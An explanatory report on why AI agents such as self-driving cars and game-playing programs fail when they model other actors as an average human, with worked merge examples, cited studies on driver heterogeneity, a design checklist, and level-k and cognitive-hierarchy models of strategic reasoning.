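# Failures of AI agents that treat other actors as an average human

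## How AI agents predict other actors

In 2016, a self-driving car that Google was testing predicted that a bus would slow down, moved into its path and struck its side, according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*. An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot, a program that plays a card game with a human partner, or a language model that carries out tasks for a user. Most agents act among others, mainly people, and need to predict what they will do because the value of an action depends on how they behave next. The part of an agent that predicts what a person will do is its human model. The easiest way to build one is to describe how people typically behave and apply that description to everybody. Such an average model can be accurate over a whole population and still fail with a bus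 driver, an expert or a cheat.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent more broadly, as a function that takes some of the observed history and predicts a property of that agent, such as its goal or playing style. In this report, the property is nearly always the agent's next action.

### A merge in numbers

Suppose a self-driving car is deciding whether to pull out in front of an oncoming driver. The figures below are illustrative and count the car's own gain or loss.

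| | Other driver yields | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car pulls out | +1 | −20 |
| Car waits | 0 | 0 |

Pulling out saves a little time if the other driver yields and causes a crash if they don't. If the time saved has a value of 1, a crash has a value of −20, and the other driver yields with probability p, the expected value of pulling out is p − 20(1 − p), or 21p − 20. This is positive only when p is above 20/21, about 95%.

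The other driver's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here, the single number p describes the whole policy. The car's best response is the action with the highest expected value if its prediction of that policy is right, which means pulling out when p is above 95% and waiting otherwise.

Now suppose the traffic consists of two types, where a type is a group of actors who share a policy. Car drivers make up 95% of the traffic and yield 99% of the time, while bus drivers make up the other 5% and yield 60% of the time. The 95% and 5% shares are the type distribution. Drivers overall yield about 97% of the time, so a car that uses only this figure pulls out at every opportunity and gains 0.38 per merge on average. The 97% figure is correct, but when the car pulls out in front of a bus, it crashes two times in five and loses 7.4 on average (0.6 − 8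 = −7.4).

### Recorded behaviour

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) sorts models of human behaviour into those that imitate recorded behaviour and those that assume people are roughly rational. An agent can also train with copies of itself instead of using either kind of model.

Imitation in its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the standard recipe. Take N recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a that somebody took in it, and find the policy π with the smallest average error:

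(1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far the model's output is from what the person did. The formula doesn't include who the person was. It sums over records from thousands of drivers, so the model can at best reproduce their pooled behavior. With squared error as ℓ, the best output for a situation is the mean of the actions people took in it. With cross-entropy, the usual choice when there is a short list of possible actions, the best output gives each action a probability equal to its share of the actions people took in that situation.

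An agent that predicts the average of human behaviour can predict something that nobody does. *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (Zheng, Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traffic light about to turn red, where some drivers brake and others speed up. Averaging the two produces a prediction that the car will stop in the middle of the junction. Many newer predictors avoid this by giving several possible paths, each with its own probability. But those probabilities still describe drivers as a group unless something in the input shows which sort of driver this is. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), which deals with the same decision at signals, adds a profile of each driver's past behaviour, on the grounds that motion alone is not enough to predict who will stop.

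Large public driving datasets contain little information that distinguishes one kind of driver from another. The self-driving company Waymo publishes a dataset that sorts road users into vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and gives their dimensions (*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, 2025), so a bus appears as a long vehicle. A model could in principle learn from length that buses yield less often, but length does not distinguish a learner from a taxi driver.

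Unusual drivers may also be scarce in driving datasets. Zheng and colleagues examined four datasets, three of them from real roads, using a scheme that sorts driving into six styles from "aggressive" to "timid". Three of the six, including both extremes, never appeared. They also report that prediction gets worse as driving gets more aggressive. On nuScenes, a standard set of city recordings, a strong predictor's best guess ended 4.5 metres from the true end point for "reckless" drivers and 1.6 metres for the milder "threatening" ones. Both results are uncertain. The scheme labels any car without neighbours "threatening" by default, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may work poorly in dense city traffic. The error over all drivers was also 4.5 metres, which is possible only if nearly every driver in the test was labelled "reckless". *PersonaDrive* (2026) argues that many current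 predictors still do not reflect how much driving varies with urgency, cargo or mood.

Rahmani and colleagues describe how simulation designers often copy one cloned policy into all the surrounding cars. A self-driving system trained in such a simulation encounters copies of the same driver, with some random variation.

### Noisy rationality

Where records are scarce, a designer can assume that people know what they want and mostly choose it. The usual rule makes the probability of an action a proportional to the exponential of its value:

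P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Dividing each of these terms by their sum over all available actions gives the probability of each action. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies the rule to a small drone that has to avoid a person walking through a room. A step by the person has a high value if it leads directly to their destination.

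The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At a β of zero all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the person comes ever closer to always choosing the best one. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the rule gives the better action a probability of 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, 95% at β = 3 and over 99% at β = 5. Roboticists call this Boltzmann rationality. Maghsudi and Davy (2020), in *Computational Models of Human Decision-Making With Application to the Internet of Everything*, give the same formula under its name in game theory, quantal response, where the value of an action depends on what the person believes others will do. (Level-k models, in which people reason a limited number of steps about each other, are one way to fill in those beliefs.)

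The rule becomes an average model when it uses the same β for everyone. This is common practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's choices between answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the usual formula there amounts to setting β to 1. Choices alone are not enough to estimate β, because doubling β and halving all the values leaves every probability unchanged, so an estimate requires a task in which the values are already known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that a robot which infers people's wishes from their behaviour becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, and may then take their mistakes for wishes.

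Some people's behavior fits no value of β. Suppose the model in the merge assigns yielding a value 1 higher than driving on. A β of 3.5 then reproduces the 97% yielding rate of traffic as a whole, and a β of 0.4 reproduces the bus drivers' 60%, though it attributes to carelessness what may be due to a timetable. Even at β = 0, the predicted driver yields half the time, so no value of β describes a driver who never yields. This is misspecification, which means that no setting of the model matches the real actor.

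The noisy-rational rule also fails to account for habits. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a person who walks to work by route A for four days although route B is shorter. The rule treats each day's choice as independent of earlier days, so it still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence. In some of Laidlaw and Dragan's test environments, the rule predicted people no better than chance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that random noise cannot account for all the ways people depart from the best choice.

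### Copies of the agent itself

In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies of itself, without human data, so it learns a policy suited to partners who think as it does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why this has worked so well in Go and StarCraft but should work badly in teamwork. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for the best possible opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent counts on its partner to play perfectly and heads for the branch worth 8, but the human takes the wrong turn and both get 1, the worst possible result.

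Agents that train together also develop private conventions. Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. In a narrow ring-shaped kitchen, the agents had usually learned to rely on moving in one direction for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agent and the human kept colliding until the human gave way. This has the same effect as using an average model, although nobody measured an average, because the agent treats everyone it meets like the one partner it trained with.

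### Three kinds of error

The average itself may be wrong. If drivers in a new city yield 90% of the time but the car still uses a figure of 97%, it loses an average of 1.1 per merge. This error can affect self-play agents that have never interacted with people, models that use a conventional value of β, and models based on records from another place. It is comparatively easy to find because it shows up in the overall figures, and new records from the right population correct it.

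An accurate average can also give a wrong prediction for an unusual individual, as it does with the buses in the example. The car needs a way to tell a bus from other traffic, since more records of the same kind would only make the 97% more precise. After the crash, Google modified its software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield, Rappler reported. But each added distinction leaves fewer records in each group to learn from. Albrecht and Stone note that a model that takes too little of the history into account predicts unreliably, while one that takes in too much learns slowly.

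Finally, people may change their behaviour because of the agent. Traffic researchers call this behavioural adaptation, which *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) defines as the adjustments drivers make when they deal with an automated car instead of a human driver. Many models of people leave it out. Fisac and colleagues explicitly assume that the person does not react to the drone, and Albrecht and Stone report that early methods generally assumed that behaviour was fixed, to keep the problem manageable.

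Recordings from Waymo's cars suggest how large the effect might be. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which a human driver cut in ahead of another human. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the human. Drivers cutting in ahead of Waymo cars were also going faster, which suggests that the two groups came partly from different kinds of road, but the difference in gap remained (7.51 against 9.25 metres) when the study compared only cases at similar speeds. Gaps under 5 metres, however, were rarer in front of the Waymo cars. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will brake, or they may have learned, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and that a shorter gap in front of it is safe enough.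 The recordings cannot separate these explanations, but either way, a planner that uses a model fitted to how people treat each other would overestimate the typical gap by about two metres.

Other evidence on adaptation is less uniform. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) found that people in a driving simulator drove differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites an experiment in which drivers changed their behaviour only when they could see that the car was automated. It also cites a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps but followed other cars much as usual. Some researchers attribute the reaction more to a driver's trust in the technology than to anything the car does.

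People also react to AI agents outside driving, and data collected before an agent was present doesn't contain those reactions, however large the sample. *Toward Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (2021) warns that people near a robot may pay less attention than usual because they presume that keeping a safe distance is the robot's job. If so, a β fitted to how people behave around other people would be too high. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a study of people who solve problems together with AI models, concludes that the human adapts to the AI but current models do not adapt to the human.

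### Who counts as atypical

An actor is atypical for a given agent if their policy differs from the average model enough to change the agent's best response. In the example, a driver who yields 90% of the time is atypical because the car should wait. A driver who always yields also differs from the average, but is not atypical because the car would still pull out.

Professionals and experts often behave differently from the average human. A bus driver's training, timetable and passengers, for example, give them reasons for acting that other drivers lack. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) notes that behaviour cloning may struggle to model strong players in games that require long-term planning. Novices perform below the average, often because they repeat the same mistake, which the noisy-rational rule treats as a series of unrelated slips. A model built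 around the rules assigns almost no probability to what rule-breakers do. Officials can also suspend the rules for everyone else. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, drivers no longer respond to the signal as usual.

Other AI systems may not behave like an average human, and when many copies of one system are in use, a wrong prediction about one copy is wrong about all of them. Adversaries are unusual and also adapt to the agent. They can study it first and then choose the behaviour against which its response to an average person works worst.

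## Deciding whether an average model is good enough

### The case for the average

In the merge among cars and buses, the value of pulling out is 21p − 20, where p is the other driver's chance of yielding. Because this value is linear in p, averaging the chances of yielding before calculating the value gives the same result as calculating the value for each type of driver and then averaging. The car gains 0.79 per merge with car drivers and loses 7.4 per merge with bus drivers. Weighted by the drivers' shares of 95% and 5%, these values average 0.38, which is also the value calculated from the overall yielding rate.

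The same holds for any number of types and actions. Write u(a, s) for the expected payoff of the agent's action a against an actor with policy s, and wᵢ for the share of type i, whose policy is sᵢ. In a single encounter,

u(a, Σ wᵢsᵢ) = Σ wᵢ u(a, sᵢ)

The left side is the payoff against the mixture, an imaginary actor who takes each action with its average probability across the types. The right side is the average payoff against the real types. The two are equal for every action, so the best response to the mixture is also the best response to the population. An agent therefore loses nothing by treating everyone as the mixture if it cares only about its average payoff, has the right type distribution and cannot tell the types apart. *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents* (Smith, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for games with a single situation.

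A wrong average model can be harmless, because a prediction matters only through the action it leads to. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019), a study of human-robot interaction, describes an early experiment in which a robot car came up behind a human driver to get them to move out of the way. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan, because they also predicted that the driver would leave the lane.

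Some apparent differences between people also disappear once a model accounts for their circumstances. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) distinguishes people who respond differently to the same situation from people who are in different situations. If bus drivers refused to yield only when pulling away from a stop, and car drivers in that position did the same, a single policy that takes the stop as an input would predict both groups' behavior.

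The equation rests on four assumptions: the model averages probabilities, the encounter ends after one move, only the average payoff matters, and the weights match the actors the agent will meet.

### Averaging paths or parameters

A model that averages paths instead of probabilities can predict something that nobody does, as with the drivers at the changing traffic light. If half the people in a corridor pass a robot on the left and half on the right, their average path runs straight into the robot, although averaging the probabilities would give that path a probability of zero. The robot may then step aside into the path of someone who would have walked past it.

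*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) tested a predictor for Uber's self-driving cars. When the predictor could give only one path for a car at a junction, it gave roughly the mean of going straight on and turning right. Over the whole test, its error six seconds ahead was 4.14 metres. Allowing three paths, each with its own probability, cut the error to about 2.3 metres when training corrected only the path closest to what the driver did. When training corrected all three paths in proportion to their probabilities, the error was still 4.13 metres. A predictor can also guess the manoeuvre before it draws the path, though *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction For Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019) points out that this goes wrong when the driver intends a manoeuvre that is not on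 the predictor's list.

Averaging a parameter causes similar trouble. If yielding is worth 1 more to the other driver than driving on, the noisy-rational rule predicts that a driver with a β of 0 yields half the time and a driver with a β of 8 nearly always yields. If half the drivers are of each kind, 75% yield overall. Their mean β is 4, for which the rule predicts 98%. With the payoffs of the bus example, a car that used the mean β would calculate an expected gain of 0.62 per merge but lose 4.25 on average.

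Fitting a single β to everyone's pooled records corrects the prediction for this junction, where a β of 1.1 reproduces the 75%. At a junction where yielding is worth 3 more than driving on, the fitted rule predicts 96%, which is high enough for the car to pull out, but the real figure is still 75%. Psychologists have long known about this problem. *Using a multinomial tree model for detecting mixtures in perceptual detection* notes that many investigators have shown group averages can give biased fits when the model is non-linear, as the noisy-rational rule is.

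### The same actor at several moments

Now suppose that 80% of drivers always yield and 20% never do. A completed merge is worth 1 and a collision −50. Once the car starts merging, it cannot go back, and it collides if the other driver fails to yield at three moments in a row.

An average model that gives the driver an independent 80% chance of yielding at each of the three moments estimates the probability of a collision as 0.2³ = 0.008. By that estimate, the merge is worth 0.992 − 0.008 × 50, or about +0.59. But a driver who doesn't yield at the first moment never yields, so the true probability of a collision is 0.2, and the merge is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.2.

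The average model is right about each moment taken alone, since 80% of drivers are willing to yield at any of them. Its error is to multiply the 20% chances of not yielding as if they were independent. The more moments a designer divides the manoeuvre into, the lower the predicted collision risk, although the true risk stays at 20%. With two moments, the model predicts a risk of 4%, and the car waits. With four, it predicts a risk of 0.16% and a gain of 0.92.

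The same problem arises with less extreme types. Suppose 80% of drivers yield with probability 0.95 at each moment and the other 20% yield with probability 0.2. The average probability of yielding at the first moment is again 80%, but the true risk of three failures to yield in a row is about 10%, and the merge has an expected loss of 4.2.

The noisy-rational rule makes the same mistake about the commuter in Laidlaw and Dragan's example, who keeps taking the longer route.

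An average policy can still give the right answer if its probabilities depend on what the actor has done so far. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, needed such an average for poker programs that combine their own past strategies. For two policies π₁ and π₂ with shares λ₁ and λ₂, the average policy σ takes action a in situation s with probability

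σ(s, a) ∝ λ₁x₁(s)π₁(s, a) + λ₂x₂(s)π₂(s, a)

Here x₁(s) is the probability that someone following π₁ would have made all the choices that lead to s, and x₂(s) is the same for π₂. At the first moment of the merge, both are 1, and the average driver yields with probability 0.8. The second moment comes only after a failure to yield, so x is 0 for drivers who always yield and 1 for those who never do. The average driver then yields with probability 0, which gives the correct collision risk of 0.2 × 1 × 1. With the less extreme types, the average driver's chance of yielding falls from 80% to 35% after one failure.

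This works only if the situation s includes the actor's earlier choices, but many predictors receive only the last second or two of motion. An agent can get the same result by keeping a distribution over the actor's possible policies and updating it as it watches the actor.

### Rare losses and attitudes to risk

Among the cars and buses, a car that always pulls out crashes in 3% of merges. Over 100 merges with different drivers, it has an expected gain of 38 and a 95% chance of at least one crash. Few operators would accept that risk, which suggests that −20 was too small a penalty for a crash.

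The equation still applies when a designer dislikes risk and expresses that in u by giving crashes a more negative value, because the payoff is still linear in the other driver's policy. The equation is not enough when the requirement concerns something other than an average, such as the worst case or the risk with each kind of driver. For example, the car crashes in 3% of merges overall, so it meets a requirement to crash in fewer than 5%. But it crashes in 40% of merges with buses, so it falls far short if the requirement must hold for buses too.

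Larger losses also mean that the designer needs more data to estimate the type distribution accurately enough. In the merge with three moments, the car should go ahead only if fewer than 1 in 51 drivers never yield, and a few hundred observations could be enough to check this. If the loss from a collision were 10,000 instead of 50, the limit would be about 1 in 10,000. To be 95% sure of being under it, the designer would need records of about 30,000 drivers, none of whom refused to yield. Thirty thousand records of the same few hundred commuters would not be enough, because each commuter counts only once as evidence of how common the type is.

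### Meeting a different population

The weights wᵢ should describe the actors that the agent will meet, who can differ from the general population even on the same road. *The inspection paradox is everywhere* (Downey, 2015) describes a relay race in which teams started at different times. The runners Downey overtook were usually much slower, and those who overtook Downey were usually much faster. Runners of a similar speed stayed about the same distance from Downey, so they seldom passed or were passed. In a talk of the same name, Downey applies this to drivers, who may conclude that everyone else on the motorway goes too fast or too slowly.

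A self-driving car faces the same effect. Suppose that on a long stretch of motorway, 80% of cars travel at 100 km/h, 10% at 80 and 10% at 130. The number of cars of each type that a car passes, or is passed by, is proportional to that type's share of traffic multiplied by the difference in speed. A self-driving car travelling at 100 km/h never passes a typical driver or is passed by one. Of the cars it does pass or is passed by, 40% are slow and 60% are fast. If it travelled at 80 km/h, 76% would be typical and 24% fast. So the agent's type distribution changes with its own speed, even when the other drivers stay the same.

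The agent's behaviour also determines which situations it sees. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* compared learned models that assume nothing about how people think with models that assume people pursue goals. The models without assumptions could fail to improve even with a lot of data if it came from the wrong distribution. Data recorded while the robot followed some other policy did not help, and even repeated recording under its latest policy seemed insufficient unless the robot deliberately tried unusual actions. The goal-based model transferred better to a new system. Some of its success was luck, because its wrong predictions happened to suit a robot that planned only a short way ahead.

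Selection can also be deliberate, as when adversaries seek out the agents they can exploit.

### What it is worth to know the type

If an agent could find out each actor's type before acting, it could respond to each one separately. The most it could gain from this is

Σ wᵢ maxₐ u(a, sᵢ) − maxₐ Σ wᵢ u(a, sᵢ)

The left-hand term is the average payoff when the agent picks the best action for each type. The right-hand term is the highest average payoff the agent can get by using the same action against every type. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if some action is best against every type.

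Suppose the car in the merge with three moments can also wait, for a payoff of 0. If it knows the other driver's type, it merges when the driver always yields, for a payoff of 1, and waits when the driver never yields. Its expected payoff is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If it doesn't know the type, merging has an expected payoff of −9.2, so it waits and gets 0. Knowing the type is therefore worth 0.8 per encounter.

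This is much smaller than the loss from the faulty average model, which led the car to merge and lose 9.2 each time. Correcting the collision risk removes most of that loss, even if the car still can't tell one driver from another.

The value of knowing the type depends on how common the drivers who never yield are:

| Share who never yield | Merging with everyone | Best single action | Knowing each type | Value of knowing |
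|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.95 (merge) | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 (merge) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2% | −0.02 | 0 (wait) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20% | −9.2 | 0 (wait) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | −29.6 | 0 (wait) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Knowing whether a particular driver will yield is most useful when merging and waiting are about equally good. It is less useful when non-yielding drivers are very rare, because the car seldom needs the information, or when they are very common, because the car seldom gets to merge anyway.

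These figures assume perfect knowledge. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of the drivers who never yield but also raises a false alarm for 10% of those who always do. If the car merges whenever the detector is silent, it gains 0.72 from yielding drivers and loses 0.02 × 50 = 1 to the drivers the detector misses. That is worse than waiting, so the detector is worth nothing. If it catches 99% with the same rate of false alarms, it is worth 0.62. The manoeuvre itself might be an easier source of information. If the car could start to move over, watch the other driver and pull back without losing anything, it would get the full 0.8.

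*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) makes the same argument about marketing. Suppose a company can send customers message A or message B, and spending depends on a customer's income score x, which averages 5. If A brings in 22 + 0.5x and B brings in 34 − 1.5x, B is better on average (26.5 against 24.5), but A is better for anyone with a score above 6. Choosing the better message for each customer raises the average to 26.9. If the formulas are instead 17 + 0.5x and 39 − 1.5x, customers differ from each other exactly as much as before, but A is better only for scores above 11, which hardly anyone has, so choosing individually gains nothing.

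The gains in real data vary. Shchetkina and Berman analysed two large trials of messages encouraging flu vaccination, and found that choosing the message individually beat the best single message by 4% in one and 18% in the other. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, built a test around a formula of the same form as the one above. They found no significant gain from choosing depression treatments individually, in a dataset where earlier work had concluded that everyone should get the combined treatment. They also found no significant gain among nearly 200,000 people taking online courses, where the estimated gain in completion was 0.18 percentage points, give or take 0.26. Recommending jokes individually produced a clear gain of 0.13 points out of 5. A null result applies only to the characteristics the analysts had and the choices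 they considered, so a better way of grouping people might still help.

Smith and colleagues trained two programs to play an apple-harvesting game, one against a single opponent and the other against an even mixture of three. Against that single opponent, the first program scored 228 and the second scored 208. With only five runs of each, the margins of error (21 and 16) overlap.

### What finer models cost

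An agent that distinguishes more types can do worse in practice, though never in theory, because finding the best action for each group takes far more data than finding the best one overall, as Li and Brunskill point out. The number of groups also grows quickly. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) considers k yes-or-no characteristics, which make 2ᵏ groups. Ten characteristics split 10,000 records into 1,024 groups with fewer than ten people each on average, too few to test reliably whether the finer model helps every group.

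Chess shows the cost clearly because players leave such long records. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started from a model of players in general and trained it further on one person's games. They then compared it with a model of players at that person's level:

| Games by the player | Group model predicts the move | Personal model predicts the move |
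|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

When trained on 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the group model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect over-fitting, meaning that the model learned chance patterns in those games as if they were the player's habits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of players on the chess site Lichess have played 5,000 games.

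Tang and colleagues have since cut the requirement to 20 games. They first train a model on well-documented players from every skill level, whom they call prototypes. For a new player, they find the prototypes with the most similar style, start from a weighted average of their profiles and adjust only that profile. This raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%, while adjusting a general model without the prototypes reached 51.9%. The method did worse when all the prototypes came from one skill level, so it depends on having records of someone who resembles the new player, which an agent may lack when it meets a very unusual person.

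Hierarchical models, another compromise, estimate each individual together with the spread of the whole population, so they can work with little data per person. *Small is beautiful*, a defence of studying few people in depth, warns that such models pull individual estimates towards the centre of the population and can fail if their assumptions about the population are wrong. Suppose a model assumes that drivers vary only slightly around a yielding rate of 97%, and gives that average the weight of 200 observations. After a driver has refused to yield three times out of three, the model still estimates their rate at 194/203, or 95.6%, so the car pulls out a fourth time. If the population actually consisted of 97% who always yield and 3% who never do, one refusal would have shown that this driver never yields.

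Testing a finer model also takes care, because chance differences between groups look like real ones if a designer uses the same records to choose an action for each group and to measure the gain. Li and Brunskill therefore choose the actions on one part of the data, measure the gain on another, and repeat this over many random splits. A single split is unreliable. On the depression data, a simple test that split the records once reported a significant gain in 8% of the random splits.

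### A checklist

1. Work out the probability at which the agent's best action changes. If every plausible type falls on the same side of it, keep the average model.
2. Check that the model gives probabilities for distinct actions. If it gives one average path or relies on an average parameter, fix that first.
3. Count how many times the agent deals with the same actor before the outcome is settled. If it is more than once, make each prediction depend on what that actor has already done.
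4. Set limits on serious harm for each type as well as overall, and collect enough independent records to show that the agent meets them.
5. Compare the records behind the model with a log of the actors the agent actually meets, and do so again whenever the agent's own behaviour changes.
6. Calculate the value of knowing the type for a range of plausible shares. Weigh it against the price of sensors, data and delay, allowing for the mistakes a real detector would make.
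7. Count the records available for each group, and test the finer model on people it has not seen, over several random divisions of the data. Adopt it if it improves the agent's payoff, since better predictions that never change an action are worth nothing.

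## Measuring how people differ in strategic reasoning

To estimate how useful it is to know an actor's type, a designer needs a list of types and the share of actors in each. In traffic, the list can start with visible traits, such as whether a vehicle is a bus. In a negotiation, an auction or a card game, people also differ in how far they think about what the others are thinking, which sensors can't detect. Since the 1990s, economists have measured these differences with games so simple that a player's choice gives a clue to the reasoning behind it.

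### Steps of reasoning

Suppose everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and a prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. People who pick at random average 50. Someone who expects the others to pick at random should guess two thirds of 50, or 33. Someone who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and someone who expects 22 should guess 15.

A level-k model treats each of these as a type. Level-0 players do not think about the others at all. Level-k players assume that everybody else is at level k − 1 and choose the best response. If the target is p times the average, a level-k player guesses

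50 × pᵏ

When p is below 1, this gets closer to 0 as k grows. The game's only Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own guess, is for everyone to guess 0. An agent that assumed perfectly rational opponents would guess 0 and lose to almost any real group.

A player's level describes their beliefs about the other players, and only indirectly their own intelligence. Even a brilliant player should guess 33 if they expect everyone else to guess at random.

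In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play for a prize of 20 German marks, about $13. The target was two thirds of the average guess for 67 people, half the average for 48 and four thirds of it for 51. In the two-thirds game, the average first guess was 36.7, and nobody guessed 0. Nagel counted guesses from 30 to 37 as level 1, from 20 to 25 as level 2 and from 13 to 16 as level 3. Almost half the guesses were at level 1 or 2, with few in the gap between them, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or above. The same two clusters appeared around lower numbers when the target was half the average, so people were probably reasoning from a starting point of 50 rather than just picking numbers they liked. But in the two-thirds game, at least four guesses in ten matched none of levels 1 to 3, and some people guessed more than 67, which can win only if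 nearly everyone else also guesses that high.

Two thirds of 36.7 is about 25, so a level-2 guess was close to the best available. An agent playing this game needs to predict only the average guess, because the target is the same whether everybody guesses 36.7 or half the group guesses 10 and the other half 63.4.

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Guesses fell from round to round, but the most common depth of reasoning was still two steps when Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50. In one group, the third-round average was 20.2, so a two-step guess in the fourth round was 9, and the median guess was 10. A model that had learned from the first round that level-2 players guess 22 would have predicted much too high a number in the fourth.

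### Several games for each person

A single guess is weak evidence of the rule a person is following, since someone who guesses 33 may have reasoned one step or may just like the number. In other experiments, each person played several games, in some cases without seeing any results in between. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) reviews the main ones. In 1994, Stahl and Wilson had people play ten games with three options per player. They classified roughly 25% as level 1, 50% as level 2 and 25% as players who chose the Nash equilibrium, with almost nobody at level 0. In 1995 they used twelve games and added more types, including "worldly" players, who know that the simpler types exist. They could assign many people to a single type with a probability above 90%.

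Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 2006 experiment used 16 two-player guessing games. Each player had their own range of permitted numbers and multiplier (0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5), and earned more the closer their guess was to that multiplier times the other player's guess. For example, if the other player can choose from 100 to 500 and your multiplier is 0.7, the level-1 guess is 0.7 times the midpoint of 300, or 210. The ranges and multipliers changed from game to game, so a person was unlikely to match one level's exact guesses repeatedly by chance. A fairly large share of people did match them repeatedly. The experiment also recorded which figures people looked up before guessing, as further evidence of their reasoning.

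Even so, Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014) point out in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* that Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of their 88 participants unclassified. Hahn and colleagues tried to find out how many people fit any step-by-step model, even one that gives each person a different starting point and different beliefs about the others. They recruited people online to play the guessing game with six multipliers (p) from 0.3 to 1.0 and offered a $50 prize for each. Whatever the starting point, a step-by-step reasoner's guess is a sum of positive multiples of p, p², p³ and so on. It must therefore be 0 when p is 0, rise with p, and rise faster as p gets larger. Only about 25% of players' guesses followed this pattern. That is an upper limit on the share of players who reason in steps, because someone could produce such guesses without doing so.

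This figure is much lower than the type shares from the earlier studies would suggest. Part of the difference comes from the method. A model that must assign everyone to some level plus random error will assign a level even to people whose reasoning didn't follow any of the levels.

### Cognitive hierarchy

Level-k players make a strange assumption, which is that everybody else is at exactly the same level. Under Camerer, Ho and Chong's *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), a player at level k instead expects a mix of all the lower levels and best responds to that mix. The share of people at each level follows a Poisson distribution,

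f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average level. Each share is τ/k times the share one level below, so high levels quickly become rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the growing strain on working memory, because someone at level 3 has to do all the calculations of levels 1 and 2 first. A player at level k knows the correct proportions of the lower levels but does not realise that anyone reasons as far as they do. The share they expect at a lower level h is

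f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

For an average level of 1.5, the two models give these guesses for two thirds of the average:

| Level | Share of people | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model knows about the 22% of people at level 0 and the 33% at level 1, and so expects 40% of guesses to be random and 60% to be 33.3. These average 40, and two thirds of 40 is 26.7. Over the whole population, the average guess is 33.5 and the best reply is 22.3. The guesses in the last column approach 22.3 because people at higher levels have nearly accurate beliefs about the others. In a level-k model with the same shares, the average is 30.3 and the best reply is 20.2, so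 anyone at level 3 or above guesses too low.

Camerer and colleagues estimated the average level of strategic reasoning in 24 data sets from guessing games. The estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9, with a median of 1.3 and a mean of 1.6. In 60 other games, the median was 1.55, and half the estimates were between about 1 and 2.2. They concluded that 1.5 is a reasonable default for a new game.

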